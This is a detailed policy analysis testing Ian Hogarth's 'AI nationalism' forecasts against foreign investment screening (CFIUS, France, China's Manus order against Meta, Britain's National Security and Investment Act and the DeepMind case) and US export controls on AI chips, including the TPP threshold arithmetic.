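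China's current rules, the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, took effect in January 2021. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, leads the system jointly with the Ministry of Commerce and has an office that runs the reviews. Foreign investors must file before taking any stake in defence-related sectors. In other "important" sectors, including key technologies and internet services, they must file if they will gain control. Zhou notes that the rules define control broadly. A minority investor has it if its votes, or its influence over staff, finance or technology, materially affect what the company does.

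| | Who can stop a deal | When investors must file | Time limits | Power over completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The President | For some deals in critical technologies, and some in which a foreign government has a substantial interest | 45 days, up to 45 more (60 in extraordinary cases), then 15 for the President | CFIUS can call in deals it has not cleared, and the President can order a sale |
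| France | The economy minister | When a foreigner takes control of a company in a listed activity, or a non-EU investor passes 25% of its votes (10% if its shares trade on a stock exchange) | 30 working days, then 45 | The minister can order investors to reverse a deal that lacked approval |
| China | The review office at the NDRC | For any stake in defence-related sectors, and for control in other important sectors | 15 working days, then 30, then 60 or more | The office can order a sale or a return to the previous position |

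A Chinese case that goes through all three stages can take up to 105 working days, or about five months, and longer if officials extend the last stage. But few investors seem to have used the process before 2026. According to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), most foreign investors and their advisers saw little benefit in filing before they closed a deal, because the rules set no specific penalty for failing to file and officials could at worst order them to undo the deal. The American system gives investors more reason to file, because it rewards filing with lasting protection.

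### What the official counts say

CFIUS publishes the most detailed figures. The table counts filings, so a deal can appear more than once if the companies withdrew and refiled.

| Year | Notices | Declarations | Notices withdrawn | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | – | 27 | 1 |
| 2017 | 237 | – | 74 | 1 |
| 2018 | 229 | 20 | 66 | 1 |
| 2019 | 231 | 94 | 30 | 1 |
| 2020 | 187 | 126 | 29 | 1 |
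| 2021 | 272 | 164 | 74 | 0 |
| 2022 | 286 | 154 | 88 | 0 |
| 2023 | 233 | 109 | 57 | 0 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 49 | 2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 140 | 61 | 2 |

Reviews became much more common after the essay, but bans did not. Notices and declarations rose from a combined 237 in 2017 to 440 in 2022, then settled at around 340. Presidents ruled on three deals filed between the start of 2016 and mid-2018 (1.2 a year), and on six filed in the following seven and a half years (0.8 a year).

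Most deals filed with CFIUS go through. In 2025 it cleared 67% in the first stage. Companies withdrew 61 notices but refiled 51, usually to gain time to discuss conditions. They gave up on the other ten deals, three for commercial reasons and seven because CFIUS could find no conditions that would remove the risk or because they refused the ones it offered. CFIUS cleared another 15 notices under security agreements. The President prohibited two deals, fewer than the seven that companies abandoned over security without a public order.

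A government that bans a takeover can later allow it with conditions. In January 2025 Biden prohibited the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. After a second review that year, Trump allowed the purchase under an agreement with the government.

It is impossible to say exactly how many of these cases concern AI, because CFIUS sorts companies by industry code and there is no code for AI. AI companies are most likely to be in software publishing, computer systems design, scientific research and development, or semiconductors. Together these categories made up 69 of the 200 notices in 2025 that did not concern real estate. Many of the companies in them will have had little to do with AI, and some AI companies will have been in other categories, so this is only a rough guide. Semiconductor notices rose from 4 in 2024 to 17 in 2025, but there had been 16 in 2023.

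The presidential decisions are easier to check because they are public. Besides Aixtron and Qualcomm, the targets were the chip company Lattice, a maker of hotel software, Musical.ly, land near a missile base, U.S. Steel, a maker of video equipment, and a chip business that had belonged to Emcore. None was an AI laboratory. The closest was Musical.ly, which was merged into TikTok, an app that relies on machine learning to choose videos. But that order was mostly about Americans' personal data.

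European governments also rarely block deals, doing so in about 1% of the cases they formally decided in recent years, according to the Commission. French ministers use conditions much more often, attaching them to about half of the deals they authorise. China has no comparable public record. Withers describes the Manus order as the first public block since the rules took effect in 2021, so any earlier refusals were private.

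### Meta and Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Beijing Red Butterfly Technology launched it in March 2025, and Chinese state media celebrated it as the next DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose models had startled American investors that January. Its founder and investors owned the company through entities in the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong, a common arrangement for Chinese start-ups that want foreign capital.

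That spring Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment that valued Manus at about $500 million. Critics in the United States objected to American money going to a Chinese competitor, and American officials reportedly examined the deal. According to Withers, Manus began cutting its staff in China soon afterwards. It moved its headquarters and senior researchers to Singapore and reportedly blocked Chinese visitors from its website.

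In December 2025 Meta bought it for about $2 billion, four times its valuation that spring. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that it would wind down what was left of the business in China. Those promises answered the American objection but must have strengthened the Chinese one.

The Ministry of Commerce announced on 8 January 2026 that it would check whether the sale complied with Chinese law. On 27 April the NDRC prohibited the foreign purchase of Manus and told the parties to cancel it, as reported in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026). By then Meta had owned Manus for four months and had merged the company's operations into its own.

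### The legal basis

The NDRC gave its order in a single sentence with no reasons, so outsiders have had to infer the legal basis. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) infers it from the name of the issuing office, which exists to run foreign investment security reviews. The other available laws were also poorly suited to the purpose. Officials can use China's rules on technology exports and data transfers to punish an illegal transfer, but not to undo a change of ownership. Competition law would have required evidence of harm to competition, a long review and a published decision, none of which were required for a security review.

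Several lawyers think Manus also broke the export and data rules. Withers suggests its software probably fell under a restricted category in China's export catalogue, "personalised information recommendation service technology based on data analysis". That description fits a video feed better than an agent that writes code, and Chinese officials have not confirmed that the category applied.

Jurisdiction is the harder issue because Meta had bought a company in Singapore, and the rules apply to investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly within China", according to Crowell & Moring's *China Issues Rules Governing National Security Reviews of Foreign Investment* (2020).

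One answer is that Manus had never fully left China. TechNode's *China bars foreign investment in Manus AI project* (2026) names two affiliates in Beijing that were still active in April, so Meta had bought them indirectly when it bought their parent. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) contradicts this, saying that Manus had dissolved its original Chinese company. CTILS's *The Compliance of the Meta-Manus Transaction* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at the Chinese firm JT&N, supports TechNode, saying that the Chinese companies survived but kept only minor business after the important staff and technology had moved abroad.

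The JT&N lawyers rely on a broader argument, which they call "substance over form". Manus moved its core business from one company to another under the same founders, then sold the second company to a foreign buyer. Each step might look harmless by itself, but together they transferred a Chinese business to American ownership. Chinese regulators can therefore treat them as one foreign investment under Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law, which subjects any foreign investment that may affect national security to review.

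China probably needed the broader argument. Affiliates in Beijing would give it a basis for intervening like the one the United States had with Aixtron, but Obama's order covered only Aixtron's American business, while the NDRC ordered the reversal of the entire purchase. The NDRC also referred to the Manus "project" without naming a company, which O'Melveny reads as a sign that officials were looking past the corporate structure to the Chinese business behind it. If so, China claims a say over the sale of technology that Chinese teams developed in China, even if the owner has since registered elsewhere.

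Singapore did not object to China's intervention. In July a minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that it had broken no local law, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). He added that a technology company's home government decides whether it may leave for Singapore. This was a notable concession, because Singapore's appeal to such companies depends partly on their being able to leave their home countries.

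### How Meta gave the company back

Unwinding the deal meant separating the companies' operations as well as returning the shares. From early June, Meta shut Manus and its employees out of its internal data systems and began phasing out its use of Manus's services, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Caixin's *新加坡谈Manus* (2026). *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reported that Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties by 12 June.

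The company also needed new owners. Three early backers, the Chinese investors HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent, planned to help buy it back for $2 billion, about what Meta had paid, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus was considering becoming a joint venture registered in China.

On 11 August Manus told its users that it would become independent again. Some had to back up their work because Manus was going to delete data they had created since 29 December 2025, the date it says Meta acquired it. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) reported that these users would lose access for about two days in late August. Manus formally resumed independent operations on 1 September, with its founders still in charge.

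The companies finished separating four months after the order. Separation could not remove whatever Meta's engineers had learned while the two companies worked together, which is one reason governments prefer to stop a deal before it closes. It is also unclear how the NDRC would have forced an American company to sell a Singaporean one, but Meta had good reason to cooperate because Chinese companies spend billions of dollars a year advertising with it.

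### Nationalism or a missed filing?

The case looks like the best evidence for Hogarth's claim, but the JT&N lawyers present it as a failure of compliance. In their account, nobody filed, the founders moved the business abroad in stages, and the state responded to what looked like evasion. The lawyers insist that China still supports international cooperation in AI, and they advise companies to file early and offer conditions. On this view, an openly negotiated sale might have gone through.

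Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, agrees that apparent evasion counted against Manus but doubts that paperwork was the main problem. He thinks the most important reason was probably that China was determined to protect its position in advanced technology, especially AI agents, and to avoid strengthening an American rival. He also notes that before the current rules existed, Chinese regulators stopped Coca-Cola from buying the juice maker Huiyuan, and the American investment firm Carlyle failed to buy the machinery maker Xugong. These cases are consistent with China guarding its strategic industries, but they also show that it was willing to turn away foreign buyers, even in a consumer business like juice, long before it cared about AI.

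Beijing's next steps favour Zhou's reading. Less than two months after the order, it announced new rules on investment abroad to restrict such deals, according to *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026). Withers also cites news reports that large technology companies, including ByteDance and the AI developer Moonshot AI, would need government approval before taking American capital, which Beijing would hardly have needed to require if it wanted only better paperwork.

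### Stopping deals without banning them

Published bans are the easiest interventions to count, but probably among the least common. The seven deals that companies abandoned over security in 2025 led to no public order, and the law requires CFIUS to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, with few exceptions. Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026) notes that the share of notices with conditions or other protective measures held at 12% for a second year while abandoned deals increased. News of a case involving AI occasionally leaks. In 2023 a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco sold its stake in Rain AI, a Californian start-up that designs AI chips, reportedly because CFIUS told it to.

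No agency can count the deals that companies never attempt, but Chinese share listings give an idea of how quickly companies respond to signals from a regulator. Many Chinese start-ups put an offshore holding company above the Chinese business, partly to make foreign investment easier, and later list that holding company in Hong Kong. In 2026 China's securities regulator began discouraging the practice without changing the law. It reportedly cleared one such listing in the first quarter, compared with about 20 over a similar period in 2025. The pressure affected AI and robotics companies, among others.

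Screening also depends heavily on who is buying. Investors from China filed more notices with CFIUS in 2025 than those from any other country (33), but investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most separate deals, so Chinese buyers must have refiled unusually often. Meanwhile, the Treasury launched a pilot scheme to speed up investment from allies and partners, and the United States obtained commitments on investment security in some of its trade agreements for the first time. Hogarth wrote about domestic and foreign companies, but the American system increasingly treats investors from friendly countries differently from those of rivals, and encourages friendly countries to screen the same rivals.

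Companies have found ways to get an AI start-up's technology and staff without buying the start-up. In 2024 Microsoft paid about $650 million, mostly to license the models of the American start-up Inflection, and hired most of its staff. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, also American, a few months later. Both deals were between American companies, so they tested competition law rather than foreign investment rules. A foreign buyer could try the same thing, and a review focused on shares and control might miss it.

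Licensing Manus's software and hiring its founders would not necessarily have protected Meta, because China could still have invoked its export rules, which apply to technology whether or not a company is sold. The knowledge people take with them when they change jobs is harder to control, and no investment screening law gives a government much power over it.

### Verdict on the takeover and investment claims

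Hogarth was partly right about takeovers. Governments acquired the powers he expected within the few years he allowed. The United States and France did so in 2018, the EU in 2019, China in 2020 and Britain in 2021. Several of these systems mention AI by name, which supports his account of the cause. But he also predicted that governments would block more takeovers of AI companies, and by mid-2023 the public record contained very few clear examples. American presidents were prohibiting fewer deals than when he wrote, and none of those deals was for an AI laboratory.

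Hogarth's suggestion that states might reverse completed takeovers came true in April 2026, almost three years late even on a generous reading of "the next few years". Apart from the timing, the Manus case fits his forecast closely. A government forced a foreign technology giant to give up an AI start-up it already owned, apparently to keep the technology from a rival. Hogarth had imagined Britain doing this to Google. However, this is only one case, and the government has never explained its decision.

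Hogarth was also partly right about foreign investment, and here the change came sooner. FIRRMA brought small stakes under review within two months of the essay, and filings nearly doubled in the five years to 2022. Governments mostly used the new power to attach conditions or ask for more time, and let nervous investors withdraw. Because so much of this is secret, the published figures don't show whether governments have stopped a handful of AI investments or several dozen.

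## Britain as the test case: DeepMind and the companies Hogarth named

Google bought DeepMind for £400 million in 2014, after the laboratory had built a program that taught itself to play Atari video games and two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Hogarth found it hard to believe that the sale had left Britain better off. He asked whether the government should have blocked it, and whether there was still a case for buying DeepMind back and making it independent.

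In 2014 ministers could hardly have stopped the sale of DeepMind. The Enterprise Act 2002 let them intervene in mergers on national security grounds, but normally only if the target had a British turnover above £70 million or the deal created or increased a 25% share of a market. DeepMind had almost no revenue. On 11 June 2018, two days before Hogarth's essay came out, the government lowered these thresholds for military technology, computing hardware and quantum technology. It did the same for AI in July 2020. Hogarth wrote that if Amazon, Google or Tencent made a multi-billion-dollar offer for a British AI company, the government would do "nothing". His claim was already a little out of date for chip designers, which the June 2018 change covered, but it was still fair for a laboratory like DeepMind.

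He thought the bigger obstacle was political. Conservative MPs answered him by citing British Leyland, a carmaker the state rescued in 1975 and then subsidised for years as it declined.

### What independence would have cost

Hogarth estimated that an independent DeepMind would have needed to raise close to half a billion dollars between 2014 and 2018 to carry out a similar plan. He doubted that anyone would have given that much to a company without revenue in 2014, before SoftBank's Vision Fund made very large start-up investments common. He concluded that selling to Google was probably the most ambitious path open to the founders.

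Hogarth's figure works out at a little over $100 million a year, but DeepMind was soon losing far more than that. It lost £470 million in 2018, more than his estimate for the previous four years combined, and £477 million in 2019. Either loss exceeded all the new public money for British AI that ministers had announced in April 2018. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

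OpenAI is the closest test of the counterfactual. It began in 2015 as an independent non-profit with rich backers. By 2019 it had set up a profit-making arm and taken $1 billion from Microsoft, which also supplied its computers. Microsoft reportedly committed another $10 billion in 2023, and in March 2025 OpenAI announced a round of up to $40 billion led by SoftBank. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, took $8 billion from Amazon and billions more from Google.

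An independent DeepMind would therefore probably have needed the backing of a large cloud company by about 2019, and Britain had none. But Microsoft and Amazon funded AI laboratories without buying them, so DeepMind might have stayed under British control on American money if it had survived until investors were willing to spend that much. A government could have helped to fund it through the roughly five years before then, at a cost of perhaps £1–2 billion. Buying the company back in 2018 would have cost much more. At $10 billion, the middle of the three prices Hogarth suggested, the purchase would have cost about £7.5 billion, before researchers' salaries.

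Google provided computing power as well as money. DeepMind generated AlphaZero's practice games on 5,000 of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, at a time when no British institution had anything comparable. It also used these chips to train AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Two DeepMind scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work. An independent DeepMind might well have had the same ideas but been unable to test them.

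The argument that Britain lost something important is about control. The researchers stayed in London, along with their salaries and the start-ups some of them later founded, but the profits and final decisions went to California. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more autonomy from Google and did not get it, according to press reports in 2021. DeepMind's American owner also has to obey the American government. In 2026 a committee of MPs warned that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for critical technologies, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. British ministers can still work with DeepMind, which is a partner in the AI biosecurity laboratory they announced that October, but they have to ask for its cooperation.

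Reversing DeepMind's sale to Google is no longer realistic. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and the combined staff build the Gemini models that Google's products depend on. Meta needed four months to separate itself from Manus after owning it for only four months, and Google has owned DeepMind for nearly thirteen years.

### The companies that were still independent

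Hogarth named five other British companies, which he called "still independent startups". One of them, Ocado, was an odd choice, since its shares had traded in London since 2010. He also mentioned Arm, the Cambridge designer of the processors in most of the world's phones, as a model of a great British technology company. The Japanese group SoftBank had bought Arm two years earlier.

| Company | Business | What happened | Price | Government action |
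|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore | AI chips | SoftBank bought it in July 2024 | Undisclosed, reportedly about $600 million | No published order |
| Darktrace | Cybersecurity | Thoma Bravo, an American private equity firm, bought it in October 2024 | $5.3 billion | No published order |
| BenevolentAI | Drug discovery | Listed in Amsterdam in 2022; merged into Osaka Holdings, a private Luxembourg company, in 2025 | Merger, no sale price | No published order |
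| Prowler | Decision-making software | Renamed itself Secondmind in 2020 and turned to software for car engineers | No known sale | None |
| Ocado | Warehouse automation | Still listed in London; sold half of its grocery business to Marks & Spencer in 2019 | £750 million for that half | None |
| Arm | Processor designs | SoftBank bought it in 2016; Nvidia's bid failed in 2022; listed in New York in 2023 | £24.3 billion in 2016 | Accepted binding promises on jobs and headquarters in 2016; investigated Nvidia's bid |

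Amazon, Google and Tencent bought none of the five, though Ocado's shares jumped in June 2023 on a rumour that Amazon was interested in buying it. The foreign buyers were an investment group and a private equity firm.

Graphcore is the most instructive case, because banning its sale might not have helped it. Investors valued the company at about $2.8 billion in 2020, but SoftBank appears to have paid less than the roughly $700 million the company had raised. Graphcore had struggled to win customers from Nvidia. In 2023 its chief executive, Nigel Toon, asked the government to reserve part of a £900 million computing programme for British chips, but the government's next big AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, used Nvidia chips. Of the nine actions on Hogarth's list, the fifth, making the state a key customer, would have helped Graphcore most.

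### Nvidia and Arm

On 13 September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion in cash and shares. Arm licenses its chip designs to hundreds of companies, many of which compete with one another, and does not sell its own chips at scale. These companies trust Arm because it has no reason to favour any of them, whereas Nvidia would have had one. Hermann Hauser, who helped found Arm, campaigned for the government to stop the sale.

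The two companies expected to finish in about eighteen months. Within weeks, Hogarth and Benaich predicted in that year's State of AI Report that they would fail to finish.

British ministers intervened in April 2021 on national security grounds under the Enterprise Act. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which investigates mergers, then examined competition too. It reported that summer that Nvidia could restrict its rivals' access to Arm's designs, or make them worse, in markets such as data centres and cars. In November the culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, ordered a longer inquiry into both security and competition. The European Commission had opened its own in-depth competition inquiry in October, and in December the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal. China had not yet approved it either. Nvidia and SoftBank abandoned the deal in February 2022, and SoftBank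 kept $1.25 billion that Nvidia had paid in advance.

Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic made a detailed, public case against the deal on competition grounds. Only Britain formally made a security case, which was mostly secret and never reached a decision because the companies withdrew first. So the forecast about Arm was right, but the episode is weak support for AI nationalism. American officials went to court to stop an American champion from buying a key British company, a purchase they would have welcomed if they had been thinking as Hogarth expected.

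The failure did not return Arm to British ownership either. British ministers lobbied for a London listing, but SoftBank listed the company in New York in September 2023 and kept about 90% of the shares.

### The National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021, which now governs such sales, came into force in January 2022, a month before Nvidia gave up. It removed the turnover threshold and made notification compulsory in 17 sensitive sectors, including AI. An investor whose stake in such a company will pass 25% must tell the government and wait for approval. A deal completed without approval is void, and the investor risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). The government had not imposed such a fine by March 2026. Ministers can also call in an unnotified deal up to five years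 after it closes.

The AI category covers only some AI companies. The regulations, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), define AI broadly, as technology for training or programming a machine to perceive its environment, interpret data and make predictions or decisions. But *Schedule 3 Artificial intelligence* limits the duty to notify to companies that research or develop AI for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cybersecurity. Darktrace clearly fits. DeepMind in 2014, with a program that played Atari games, would quite possibly have fallen outside these rules, although ministers could still have called in the deal for review.

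A planned revision would fix part of this. In March 2026, the UK government responded to a consultation on its *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026). It said it would focus the category on companies that create or modify AI systems and leave out most of those that only use them. The draft also added work that creates or improves the capabilities of AI, which describes a laboratory's work much better.

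The annual figures come from the Cabinet Office's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) and, for the latest year, from Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026). A final order imposes conditions on a deal, blocks it or unwinds it.

| Year to 31 March | Notifications | Call-ins | Final orders | Blocked or unwound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 906 | 41 | 5 | 0 |
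| 2025 | 1,143 | 56 | 17 | 1 |
| 2026 | 1,324 | 60 | 9 | 1 |

Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) reports that ministers blocked only one deal in the latest year, a joint venture between a Chinese materials company and the British company Versarien. Clifford Chance does not list AI among the sectors involved in that year's final orders. The year before, officials called in about ten deals that they linked to AI, then closed those cases without an order. Orders that year touched every compulsory sector except synthetic biology and transport, so at least one other AI-linked deal did receive an order.

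The Act is also less nationalist than a ban on foreign buyers. British investors must notify too, and they were involved in 72% of notifications and five of the nine orders in the latest year. Chinese investors were involved in under 5% of notifications but 30% of call-ins, so officials clearly consider where the investor comes from.

Ministers have used the Act to block or undo deals in fields close to AI at least twice. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its machine-vision technology to a Beijing company. That November they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a Welsh factory it had taken over the year before. So Britain has reversed a completed takeover, as Hogarth suggested it might, but the factory made fairly simple chips. Britain could not use the Act to reverse Google's takeover of DeepMind, because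 it covers only deals completed since 12 November 2020.

### The state as investor

Britain began buying into AI start-ups much later. The UK government announced that its £500 million Sovereign AI Unit had made its first equity investment in April 2026, in Callosum, an AI infrastructure company, and had given six other start-ups time on public supercomputers. In return, some of the six gave the unit a right of first refusal, meaning that it can take up a future investment before they offer it to others.

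The unit works like a venture capital firm with a few privileges of the state. The UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups* says the unit invests £1 million to £10 million at a time on market terms, and can also offer fast visas, government contracts and up to a million hours of GPU time. These terms include no general power to veto a sale, so if Google bid for one of the unit's companies, ministers would have to rely on the 2021 Act. The fund's website also lists AlphaFold among Britain's achievements, under the words "built here", but doesn't mention who owns it.

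In November 2026 the fund joined a round of more than £500 million for Fractile, which designs AI chips. The round valued the company at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). If the fund kept to its £10 million ceiling, it owns at most 0.2% of Fractile. Alphabet's CapitalG also invested in the round. Twelve days later the fund backed Agon, which builds simulated battlefields for testing military AI, in a $70 million round. Wraight reported in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal* (2026) that the size of the state's share is undisclosed.

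The budget has grown, though official accounts of it differ. In October the Treasury promised the fund another £60 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). A month later the Cabinet Office gave the figure as £140 million (*Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*, 2026). The extra £80 million may be the growth of a separate scheme for buying from British AI companies, which started at £100 million in August and had reached £180 million by December. Its first contracts went to Doubleword and Arondite, which keep the rights to what they develop (Wraight, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, 2026). Graphcore had asked for this kind of help three years earlier.

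British technology executives want far more, and in September 2026 they asked the government to invest £20 billion in sovereign AI (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). In 2018, Hogarth had complained that Britain was spending only about £500 million of public money on AI over several years, the same amount as the fund's original budget. He asked what would happen if it spent something closer to its annual defence budget of £45 billion.

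### Verdict on Britain

Britain did part of what the essay urged. It moved to protect its companies within the few years Hogarth allowed, when a Conservative government passed the Act. He had thought the party was too frightened by British Leyland to intervene. Ministers then let foreign buyers acquire Graphcore and Darktrace without any published conditions. They may have had good reasons, since Graphcore needed the money and neither buyer came from a rival state, but Hogarth wanted companies that could act independently of America as well as China.

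The government began investing directly eight years after the essay, under Labour, and the sums are still small compared with what a single successful chip start-up can raise privately. Britain did nothing to restore the independence of DeepMind, the example Hogarth cared about most. His diagnosis has held up better than his remedy. He was right that the country would regret having so few AI companies of its own, and ministers now say much the same in their press releases, but he underestimated how quickly the cost of keeping one would rise.

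## Export controls and limits on investment abroad

Export controls on chips became the most important measure in the contest over AI. Hogarth knew that chips were China's weak point, but he did not include export controls in his list of state actions.

Hogarth had a recent example in ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its business within weeks because it could not build its products without American parts. President Trump lifted the ban that July in return for a large fine and new management. Congress was meanwhile considering the Export Control Reform Act, which passed in August and is the main legal basis for the chip rules that followed.

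### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the export rules. It sets a performance threshold above which chips need a licence to be sent to certain countries. In 2022 it adopted a "presumption of denial" for applications to send advanced chips to China, which means it normally refuses them.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply a company with a Chinese parent, even if the company's data centre is outside China. BIS reminded exporters of this requirement in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

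Nvidia designs these chips in California, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss most of them. BIS controls them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to products made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS extended the rule in 2020 to any company making chips for Huawei. This let the United States stop a Taiwanese manufacturer from supplying a Chinese customer.

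BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to sell these companies many ordinary American products as well as the most advanced ones. The list's weakness is that a business can escape its restrictions by changing owners. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its second phone brand, to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, and reportedly moved some of its research teams to Honor. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to buying American technology.

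### The threshold calculation

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of "multiply-accumulate" operations a second. In each of these, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which is most of what an AI model does when it runs. The industry counts this as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher or lower just because its maker quotes a different size. If the results still differ, the highest one counts.

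Chipmakers already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations in their data sheets, so the TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, the main threshold.

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, does 660 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is 660 × 8 = 5,280, which is over the limit (Tom's Hardware, *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst*). The H20, which Nvidia designed for Chinese data centres, does 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, less than half the limit.

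Lower TPP limits apply to data centre chips with high performance for their area. BIS calculates performance density by dividing a chip's TPP by its area in square millimetres. A data centre chip with a TPP below 4,800 still needs a licence if it has a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls 32 points below the TPP threshold in the first test and about 0.3 points below the density threshold in the second.

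| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations a second × bits | TPP | Area (mm²) | Density | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 989 × 16 | about 15,800 | 814 | 19.4 | Far above the limits |
| RTX 4090 | 660 × 8 | 5,280 | 609 | 8.7 | Above |
| H20 | 148 × 16 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Just below |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* describes the H200 as nine times more powerful than the rules allow, although the chip's TPP of 15,800 is only 3.3 times the main threshold. The figures differ because the density test sets a lower threshold of 1,600 for a chip this dense, and the H200's TPP is almost ten times that.

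### How Nvidia designed around the rules

BIS's first broad chip rule, issued in October 2022, required a licence only for chips that exceeded both a TPP of 4,800 and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second on the links that carry data between chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so slow links slow down the whole group.

Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips that could still calculate at full speed but had the links between chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. DeepSeek used H800s to train the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025, so its success is better evidence about the first rule's loophole than about whether a tighter rule can work.

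BIS closed the loophole in October 2023. The National Law Review (2023) reported that the agency dropped the link-speed test and added the density test. CSET suggests that officials worried about Chinese companies using weaker chips in larger numbers. Officials could have lowered the main threshold to 1,600 for everything, but this would have covered gaming chips and discontinued products they did not want to control.

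Companies had asked for more time to comply, but BIS answered in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that delaying the first rule by six months would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. That concern was reasonable, but Nvidia adapted quickly. By November 2023 it had three new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, which SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* described as "perfectly straddling the line" on performance and density.

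The H20 also exposed a flaw in BIS's measure. TPP describes how fast a chip calculates, which usually limits training. Inference, when a trained model answers questions, is more often limited by how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory. *The H20 Problem*, by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that supports strict controls, puts the chip about 20% ahead of the banned H100 at inference. Inference was becoming more important at the time because developers had found that models gave better answers if they did more computing before replying.

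### Memory, machines and friendly countries

In December 2024, BIS began requiring licences to send China high-bandwidth memory that exceeded 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. This memory is made of stacked chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Through the foreign direct product rule, the requirement also applied to SK Hynix and Samsung, the South Korean companies that make most of this memory. At the same time, BIS tightened its controls on chipmaking machines and added 140 Chinese companies to the Entity List.

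Controls on chipmaking equipment are arguably the most important part of the system, since a country that can't buy chips can try to make them. The United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own exports of this equipment in 2023, but many machines still need a licence only if the buyer is on a list. The Chinese memory maker CXMT was not listed as of September 2025, so it could keep buying American equipment. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* recommends applying these controls to all of China.

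Lists also depend on the seller knowing who the real customer is. In 2024 investigators found a chip made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's AI processors. Another Chinese company had apparently ordered it. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule that requires factories to presume that a large chip made with an advanced process is a controlled AI chip, unless an approved designer vouches for it or a trusted party shows that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

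The same month, in its last week in office, the Biden administration published the broadest rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips freely, China and other adversaries would normally be refused, and most other countries could import computing power only up to a cap. The rule also covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, which are the numbers a model learns in training.

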